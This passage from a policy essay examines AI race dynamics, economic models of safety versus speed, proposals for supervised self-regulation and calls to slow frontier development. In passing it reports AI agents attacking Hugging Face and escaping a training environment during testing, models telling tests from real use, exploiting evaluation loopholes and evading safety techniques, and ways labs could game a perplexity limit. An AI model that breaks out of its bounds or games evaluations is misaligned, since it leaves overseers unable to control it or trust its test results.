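Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is too low only when judged by the labs' combined profits. They find that society does best if nobody releases in the first period, provided that a catastrophe would do enough damage to society and the two periods matter about equally, so a safety advocate might well want even less entry.

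It would be unwise to rely on firms waiting for each other, though. In the model's main comparison, firms rush at lower levels of risk and wait for each other at higher ones, while at the highest levels no firm releases early anyway. A lab that underestimates the danger may therefore rush when it ought to wait. Waiting also helps only if the first release can fail without doing irreparable harm. In the model, a firm can end the damage by withdrawing an unsafe product, but that isn't true of an AI system that thousands of people have already downloaded.

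### More firms and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a longer race, in which firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

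When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Ten teams may still be more likely than one to find a good defence, but each may have less time to install it.

Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AGI ends in a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 100 for every firm, no matter who caused it. Success is worth 50 to the winner and nothing to the others. The winner can then expect 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, a loss of 10, and the others can each expect a loss of 40. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that is sure somebody will build it would rather be the winner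 and expect a loss of 10 than stay out and expect a loss of 40. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which the whole industry is in this position.

This could explain why some AI executives warn that the technology may be catastrophic while spending billions to build it. Huang suspects some companies of seeking rules that favour them. Bueno de Mesquita more charitably suggests that a firm may sincerely want industry-wide rules because they would ease the pressure on it to keep up.

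These motives are hard to tell apart in speeches, so lobbying is probably better evidence. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores complains that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI, which he says has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. On the kinder reading, a lab should want common constraints such as an audit that every lab has to pass. OpenAI might have objected to the details, or to different rules in every state, but the lobbying Bores describes is still some evidence against that reading in OpenAI's case.

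Dziuda finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on danger depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms can afford safety work alongside development. A tax on computing power could then make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, a proposal many competition authorities will dislike.

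### Can a promise to slow down break the deadlock?

UChicago News reports that, in the model, if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. A slower rival is less of a threat, so the others can put more into safety. Such a commitment could also help in the FOMO case above, where a lab rushes only because it expects its rival to rush.

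In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development because capabilities were outrunning safeguards. Other major developers backed the call, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes was remarkable for companies that rarely agree on anything.

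The labs agreed quickly, which suggests that they had wanted to slow down and were waiting for someone else to go first. But a lab that planned to keep racing could also say that everyone should slow down. The economists have in mind a promise that rivals believe, usually because they can check it and because breaking it would hurt the lab that made it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that the September proposals depended on the other labs acting as well and, to some extent, on government regulation. It lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump. Developers have also abandoned earlier promises to pause, which doesn't help the credibility of new ones.

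OpenAI said it would hold off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That is a more convincing signal because delaying a potentially record-breaking share offering could be costly, though companies delay them for many reasons.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. Jonas Schuett, who researches AI governance, says in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that a binding agreement between labs to pause would probably be illegal. A lab that promises to slow down alone should face less legal risk, but it takes the biggest risk if no other lab follows. A joint agreement would be safer for each lab, but labs may need the government to arrange it or grant an exemption.

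### Does safety always cost speed?

All three models assume that safety and speed conflict, but they build in the conflict differently. Armstrong and his co-authors define care as something that slows a team down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have speed and safety compete for the same budget. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms choose only when to release and don't spend anything on safety, a gap they acknowledge and would like to see filled.

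Competition and safety don't always conflict. Training on human feedback made models both more useful and, in some respects, safer. In Tsoy's model, competition even leads businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. But those were improvements that customers noticed and wanted. The conflict should be worst for work that takes weeks and doesn't help sell the product, such as checking whether a new model would help a novice make a pathogen. A lab can hire more testers and run several checks at once, but it can't do much to shorten an experiment that takes a month. Labs have reportedly cut tests short to meet release dates.

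Airlines manage to be fast and safe. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by running on time without a crash. He added that the public tolerates serious AI failures but not plane crashes. The public's intolerance of crashes is probably a large part of why airlines behave as they do. A crash is obvious, it kills the airline's own customers, and the authorities can ground the fleet. None of these conditions reliably applies to AI today.

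The models also wrongly assume that testing does no harm. In the worked example, a lab that waits and tests puts nobody at risk, but events in the summer of 2026 showed that testing can be dangerous. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone outside the company had access to the model. They also cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. Real labs may need to slow down and secure their tests as well as their releases.

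Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This weakens the case for delaying a release to test it, at least from a lab's point of view, because the test may miss the danger.

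Both editions of that report also describe how markets can fail to manage such risks. The 2025 edition, on which Choi and colleagues draw, warned that companies racing to outpace competitors may give risk management less time and money. Governments may also neglect safety policy if they think it will make them fall behind in international competition. The 2026 edition adds what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. Investors and customers, too, can't easily punish a company for a risk that nobody has yet measured. That edition also found that most risk management was still voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

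Labs also differ in how much they care about safety, whereas Choi's two firms are identical. A more conscientious lab might accept a smaller market share and wait, but conscience may not be enough. The paper quotes Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is one person's letter, but Choi and his co-authors single out Anthropic for its commitment to safety.

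### How much does being first matter?

The result in the worked example depends on the early releaser taking 80 per cent of the later market. If it took only 60 per cent, releasing alone would bring in 0.8 × 60 − 12 = 36, which is less than the 40 from waiting, and neither lab would want to go first. The break-even point is 65 per cent. If the labs split their early losses, as they do in the full model, a FOMO rush is still possible down to 57.5 per cent.

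Choi and colleagues give four reasons to expect a real advantage from being early, but they don't estimate its size. Early users supply data that improve the product and attract more users. A lab with a better model can use it to write code and build the next model faster. Customers find it inconvenient to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits and fits into their work. Finally, training costs are rising so quickly that the market may support fewer companies over time, which makes it more important to be among the first.

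However, the paper cites the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak when competitors can get similar data or when extra data soon stop helping. Technical leads in AI have also often been short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within a year other companies had caught up with it and barely surpassed it in many respects, according to *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024). Customers may still stay with a product after it stops being the best. Without good figures on that, nobody can say whether the real labs are above or below 65 per cent, and the invented numbers in the example are not evidence that they are above it.

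However, labs' beliefs about the advantage of releasing first may matter more than the actual advantage. An executive convinced that the first company to release will take 80 per cent of the market will rush, even if the real figure is 55 per cent.

The second of the four reasons also works differently from the rest, because a lab can use a model internally without releasing it. In September 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If the main advantage comes from using such a model internally, a lab can delay its release without losing that advantage. The pressure then moves to training and internal testing, where outsiders see the least and where the Hugging Face attack began.

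### Who gets to decide

In *AGI and Democracy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Harvard's Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, make a political argument that doesn't depend on any of these numbers. They start from the principle that people in a democracy govern together as equals. Building AGI would change everyone's life, and societies can choose not to build it, just as they have declined to pursue human cloning. A few people at a few companies are now making that choice for everyone. Lazar and Pascal call this "self-evidently undemocratic", and they would presumably say so even if the companies chose well.

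Lazar and Pascal don't think better corporate governance can solve the problem. Even a well-meaning board of directors can't represent all the people whose lives AGI would alter. Some labs have invited the public to comment on how their models should behave, but the labs still decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, Lazar and Pascal expect the investors' financial interests to determine its priorities, whatever its legal structure. They cite the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days.

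Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, shares this concern. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) wants labs to decide in the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, he objected that the September accord left companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He also accepts the economic argument. In 2024, he and Blair Levin warned of a "race to the bottom" in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, and called for enforceable safety standards that apply equally to every company.

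*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and the freedom to use it. This is a respectable view, and societies accept road deaths for similar reasons. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this trade. She cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. The second figure combines two issues, and some people may just not want a data centre nearby, but it doesn't suggest that the public has agreed to Altman's terms.

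Deadlines make this worse because public scrutiny is slow. A legislature may need months to hold hearings, and a journalist may need weeks to find out what a company tested. If a lab decides to release a model within days of a rival's announcement, the public can only discuss the decision afterwards. Even under California's law, the report on a new frontier model is due at release, so the public reads it once the model is already out. If the next model is a few months away, public debate may always lag behind releases.

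The slowdown proposals don't necessarily help with this. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A lab could want to set those terms even if it sincerely wants to slow down.

Supporters of the market approach would reply that the public and its representatives don't understand the technology. Pascal answers in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* that policymakers don't need deep technical knowledge to regulate AI, because they understand people and what matters to them. That seems right for deciding how much risk to accept, but it is less convincing for judging whether a particular filter works. A government would need engineers for that, as Ball pointed out.

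Elected governments aren't always more cautious than companies, which is a harder problem for the political argument. In March 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards against using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company wanted the limits in this dispute, which complicates Ramos's conclusion in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that democracies need institutions that can oversee such technologies, so that profit alone doesn't shape them. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* probably draws the better lesson, which is that there should also be an independent body that answers to neither, because companies enforce their own rules when it is convenient and governments regulate when it is politically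 useful.

The remedies for the two problems can conflict. Having fewer firms makes the race slower and safer in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but it would also leave the decisions to even fewer people. A pact between the labs has the same drawback. A publicly funded AI project appeals to both camps. The economists find that a cautious public developer could encourage private firms to be more careful, and Lazar and Pascal want a "public option" driven purely by the public interest. The project would have to stay cautious, though, and a government that believed the United States and China were in a race might tell its own lab to hurry. Pascal worries about how far talk of such a race is already driving the pace.

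## The case for self-regulation under public supervision

Supporters of supervised self-regulation agree with the market camp that developers understand their systems better than any regulator does, and with the market's critics that competition can stop a developer from acting on that knowledge. They would therefore let the industry write the detailed rules and have a public authority supervise it.

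Speed is a large part of the case for supervised self-regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. A legislature that slow can't rewrite a safety test every time models outgrow it, but a technical body might. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that even the EU's AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies composed mostly of industry participants. If governments are going to rely on the industry's expertise anyway, the important question is who has final authority over the standards.

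### How American brokers regulate themselves

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm must join to trade securities. Members' fees and other industry payments fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

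FINRA writes the rules on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and fraud, within limits the SEC sets. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A wholesale revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members, investigates suspected violations, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

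Compulsory membership is probably the most important feature of this model. A restaurant that dislikes its trade association's inspectors can quit the association and stay open, but a broker that quits FINRA has to stop trading. In the earlier example of two labs, each got 28 when both rushed and 40 when both waited. A body that both labs had to join could make them both wait, so neither could get the 52 that comes from releasing alone.

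FINRA and similar self-regulatory bodies have had scandals. In 1994 it emerged that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public. Bernie Madoff's fraud later prompted FINRA to set up a whistleblower office. Thomas reports that the SEC has compared supervised self-regulation with the alternatives and consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. However, the SEC isn't a neutral judge, because it has used this model since 1934.

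### Two versions for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, had published a more detailed plan in April. It would turn the Frontier Model Forum, to which most of the large labs already belong, into a regulator.

| | Hassabis | Thomas |
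|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose models pass thresholds on a set of capability tests; they take part voluntarily at first | Every developer above thresholds in law, such as computing power, revenue or research spending |
| Who writes the rules | A new standards body, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board | The Forum, subject to approval by a new federal agency |
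| Who checks | The body, working with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | The Forum, perhaps with outside auditors |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | The labs, through fees |
| Who punishes | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails the tests could not go on sale in the United States | The Forum, through fines, suspending a model or, in extreme cases, closing a lab; the agency has the final say |

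Thomas gives the example of a lab that builds a model scoring above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The Forum's rules then require the lab to run specified further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, the lab must add safeguards or withhold the model. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and impose a fine that carries the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could go to court itself, provided Congress had given it that power.

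Hassabis's version would start more gently, with labs voluntarily sharing models for review up to 30 days before release. The review would become compulsory once the tests had proved effective. Starting with a voluntary phase has some merit, since it is risky to give legal force to untried tests. But a lab rushing to beat a rival can skip a voluntary review, so this phase would do little about the race. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the situation became serious enough.

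Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported a week after the essay that support was building. Hassabis described his talks with the administration as very positive and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The accord the companies signed in September did not create such a body and left each company to hire its own auditor.

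Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's preference for a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the day the agency opened.

Both FINRA-style plans focus on release, which leaves a serious gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a review 30 days before release might have come too late. Thomas's Forum could presumably write rules for internal testing too, but his example doesn't include any. In a forum post about the plan, Thomas concedes that many details of adaptation and governance are still unspecified.

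### Would the largest labs write rules for themselves?

An industry-run regulator may go easy on its own members. Thomas replies that every arrangement carries this risk, including the present one, in which technology companies influence policy through private lobbying. A formal body would at least have to publish its proposed rules and let outsiders comment on them.

That reply is fair, but self-regulation would be harder in AI than in brokerage. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm matters much to it. An AI body might have a dozen, each rich and politically powerful. Thomas acknowledges this and asks for strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also sees an advantage in small numbers, because a lab can't hide among twelve as easily as a fraudster can among thousands of brokers.

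The board's composition would matter a great deal. The SEC currently requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Thomas would give every member firm a seat and add independent directors, but he doesn't say how many. With twelve member firms, the independents would need thirteen seats for a majority.

The large labs could also write rules that shut out smaller competitors. Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than among brokers, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance would add little to that. Potential competitors could object during public comment. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should protect most start-ups and universities.

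These replies are less convincing for developers of open-weight models. Suppose the body required every developer to be able to suspend a model after release. OpenAI could comply by switching off access to its servers, but a company that had let people download its model could not. The rule might be a sensible response to a real danger, but it would also remove a competitor, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had persuaded the board. Hassabis's seats for open-source representatives would help expose such a conflict, although as a minority those representatives could still be outvoted.

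### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different design called regulatory markets. Instead of one industry body there would be several private regulators, which would compete for the labs' business. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It doesn't say how to achieve it.
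2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and have to show that their methods would achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services.
4. The regulator sets technical requirements for its clients, checks their models and refuses to approve those that fall short.
5. The government monitors the regulators and takes away the licence of any that perform badly.

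Letting regulators compete for clients keeps some of what the market camp values. Each regulator has a reason to invent quicker or more accurate tests, because a better test can win clients from its competitors. Brokers have no alternative to FINRA, and an AI regulator with the same monopoly might use a poor test for years.

But a lab that can choose its regulator may prefer one that is easy to please. If one regulator takes eight weeks to complete a review and often asks for changes, while another takes two weeks and seldom does, a lab in a race has an obvious reason to choose the second. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

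Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by withdrawing licences. That should work well when failures are common. An official could count wrong answers about bookings, for example, and soon identify the lenient regulator. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe for each model, and a lenient regulator approves models with a 1 in 100 chance. After 20 approvals, there is an 82 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong (0.99^20). A strict regulator that met the target would have a 98 per cent chance of a clean record, so most of the time the two records would look identical.

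The government would therefore have to test models itself to know whether the regulators were doing their job. Thomas objects that this would duplicate the regulators' work, and would rather have one body do the audits, or have auditors check that labs followed set procedures. But some duplication may be worthwhile. A government could catch a lenient regulator by retesting a small random sample of approved models, though it would still need skilled staff and access to the models.

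Another way to discourage leniency is to punish a regulator's clients together. In a private governance scheme of the kind Ball favours, firms that join a certified body get some protection from lawsuits. If one member's safety failure causes the government to decertify the body, all its members lose that protection, so each has a reason to join a strict body and monitor the others. Thomas doubts that this would work in bodies with only a few members, where peer pressure would be weak. California's SB 813, a bill pending when he wrote, would also reward companies for getting a licensed organisation to verify them. It is voluntary, so a lab that cared more about speed could stay out.

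### The calls to slow down

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay "An Alien Mind" on 6 September 2026. He argued that labs could not responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for long because none could yet align and monitor its models reliably, Axios reports. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that he wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but neither statement set a level at which OpenAI itself would stop.

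A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

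His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, promising to admit the evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Huamani and Chan report that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

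Altman's reply gives some support to what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. The economic models in the previous section leave out this pressure from the labour market. But it works only for practices that recruits can see and care about, and Amodei is not an impartial source on his own company's influence.

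By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development. He described Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and said the company hoped to formalise them over time.

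The terms of access can limit how much the public learns from an outside assessment. In an early example, the independent evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and publishing the details might even have made the race worse, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. A public supervisor could read the full evidence in confidence, as bank supervisors do, and act on it, which is one of the better practical arguments for adding a public authority to private evaluation.

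Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A limit that kept every lab in its current position would benefit the leading lab. Amodei could be sincere and still favour terms that help Anthropic, which is a good reason to have someone else set them.

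On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

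This promise therefore binds OpenAI to very little. The company's conduct may be better evidence of its intentions. It says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. In the same post, it argued that shared rules are necessary so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

### Why the proposed limit is easy to game

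A shared limit has to be set on something measurable. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge amount of writing. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

The limit would be a floor on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Labs would promise not to go below that floor until they could monitor their models well enough. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave the word that came next a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss over a long text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity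 of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them in detail.

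Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

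Labs could also worsen a model's perplexity on purpose. Kaplan thinks a lab could adjust its training so that loss rises while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one word in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives the right word a probability of one in 500 million when it contains a Z and one in four when it doesn't. Its perplexity would be about 4.4 instead of 4, although it might be just as good at writing code or attacking a computer network.

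Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore fail to slow AI down and also make it more dangerous.

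Pachocki had anticipated some of this. He proposed using perplexity along with other measurements, and acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and does not capture advances made outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit is at least numerical.

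Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives some figures on how much of the company's research AI does and how well people oversee its agents. But Kaplan's reply doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping at any particular value. Someone would have to choose the values and look for manipulation, and an embedded evaluator who could watch the training would be much better placed than an outsider who sees only the reported figures.

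### Competition law and Congress

The antitrust problem that Schuett raised affects any joint promise to slow down, because rivals who agree to delay better products look much like rivals who agree to raise prices. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, while Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They could both be right, since a lab can admit evaluators or pause its own training without asking anyone. Kaplan says that under Pachocki's plan, labs would adopt common limits individually. This might reduce the legal risk, but any lab could decline.

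Congress wrote FINRA's structure into law, so competing brokers can set common standards through it without breaking antitrust rules. Thomas wants the same protection for AI labs. He would also give the supervising agency the final say over rules and punishments, because the US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body.

All of this requires a statute, which Congress has not passed and Trump opposes. Thomas argued in April that a deal was possible. People who want faster innovation need votes from those who worry about safety to pass a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and the safety side can't get enforceable rules if the industry blocks every bill. An industry-run body with federal backing would give both sides something. It might also suit Trump, who praises self-policing, better than Amodei's agency would. By December, however, the two sides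 had not made a deal.

Hassabis's voluntary phase could start without Congress, but it would have no power over a lab that refused to take part, and labs that used it to agree on a slowdown could still face an antitrust case. Waiting for a statute is also risky. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, the danger he described could arrive between March and September 2027, and a new agency would still have to hire staff and approve its first rules after the law passed.

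## Do customers, investors, insurers and courts make unsafe AI costly?

Without a federal statute, most of the pressure on American developers has to come from groups that can cost them money. Customers can leave, investors can sell, courts can award damages and insurers can raise premiums. But someone has to notice the harm first, and the developer has to be the one who pays for it.

### Customers

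Customers notice everyday failures quickly. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that anyone can look up how often the leading chatbots make things up, and that reviewers write at length about faulty code. Unreliable answers have slowed the use of AI in core financial work, so a developer that fixed them would win a lot of business.

AI systems are complicated, their training data are secret and the products keep changing, so many companies that want to use AI throughout their operations ask for guarantees. Trout says that liability insurance is practically a condition of selling to large companies, and that Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to cover some customers' copyright costs. Anthropic has gone further and given some indemnities (promises to pay for another party's losses) with no upper limit, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits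 a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Such a promise shifts the customer's risk to the developer. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that suppliers' caps on liability push the remaining risk onto the businesses that use AI, and from them onto consumers.

There is little good evidence on whether businesses choose or leave suppliers over safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June and attributed the lead to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic advertises its caution, so its lead is consistent with businesses paying for safety, but they may just have liked the product.

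In the clearest case of a customer dropping a developer over safety, the customer wanted fewer restrictions. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A month earlier, the Pentagon had announced that it would put xAI's chatbot Grok on its networks, during an international outcry over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. A defence department isn't a typical customer, but it is a very large one, and it penalised the stricter supplier. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now warns investors that its dispute with the government could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection.

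The Hugging Face break-in shows why an AI company's customers may have no reason to react to a safety failure. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or service, while Hugging Face said the intruders had opened five of its own customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A business that used ChatGPT to write its newsletters could have read about the attack without seeing any decline in their quality.

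### Investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company before it first sells shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section is 69,800 words long, while Meta's was 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

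Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The company also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

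Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic could face large and unpredictable claims if an agent causes harm while acting for a user, and that the company isn't sure how far its contracts would protect it. For example, an agent might book the wrong freight for a client and ruin another firm's delivery. Only the client would have agreed to Anthropic's terms, so those terms might not protect Anthropic from the other firm's claim.

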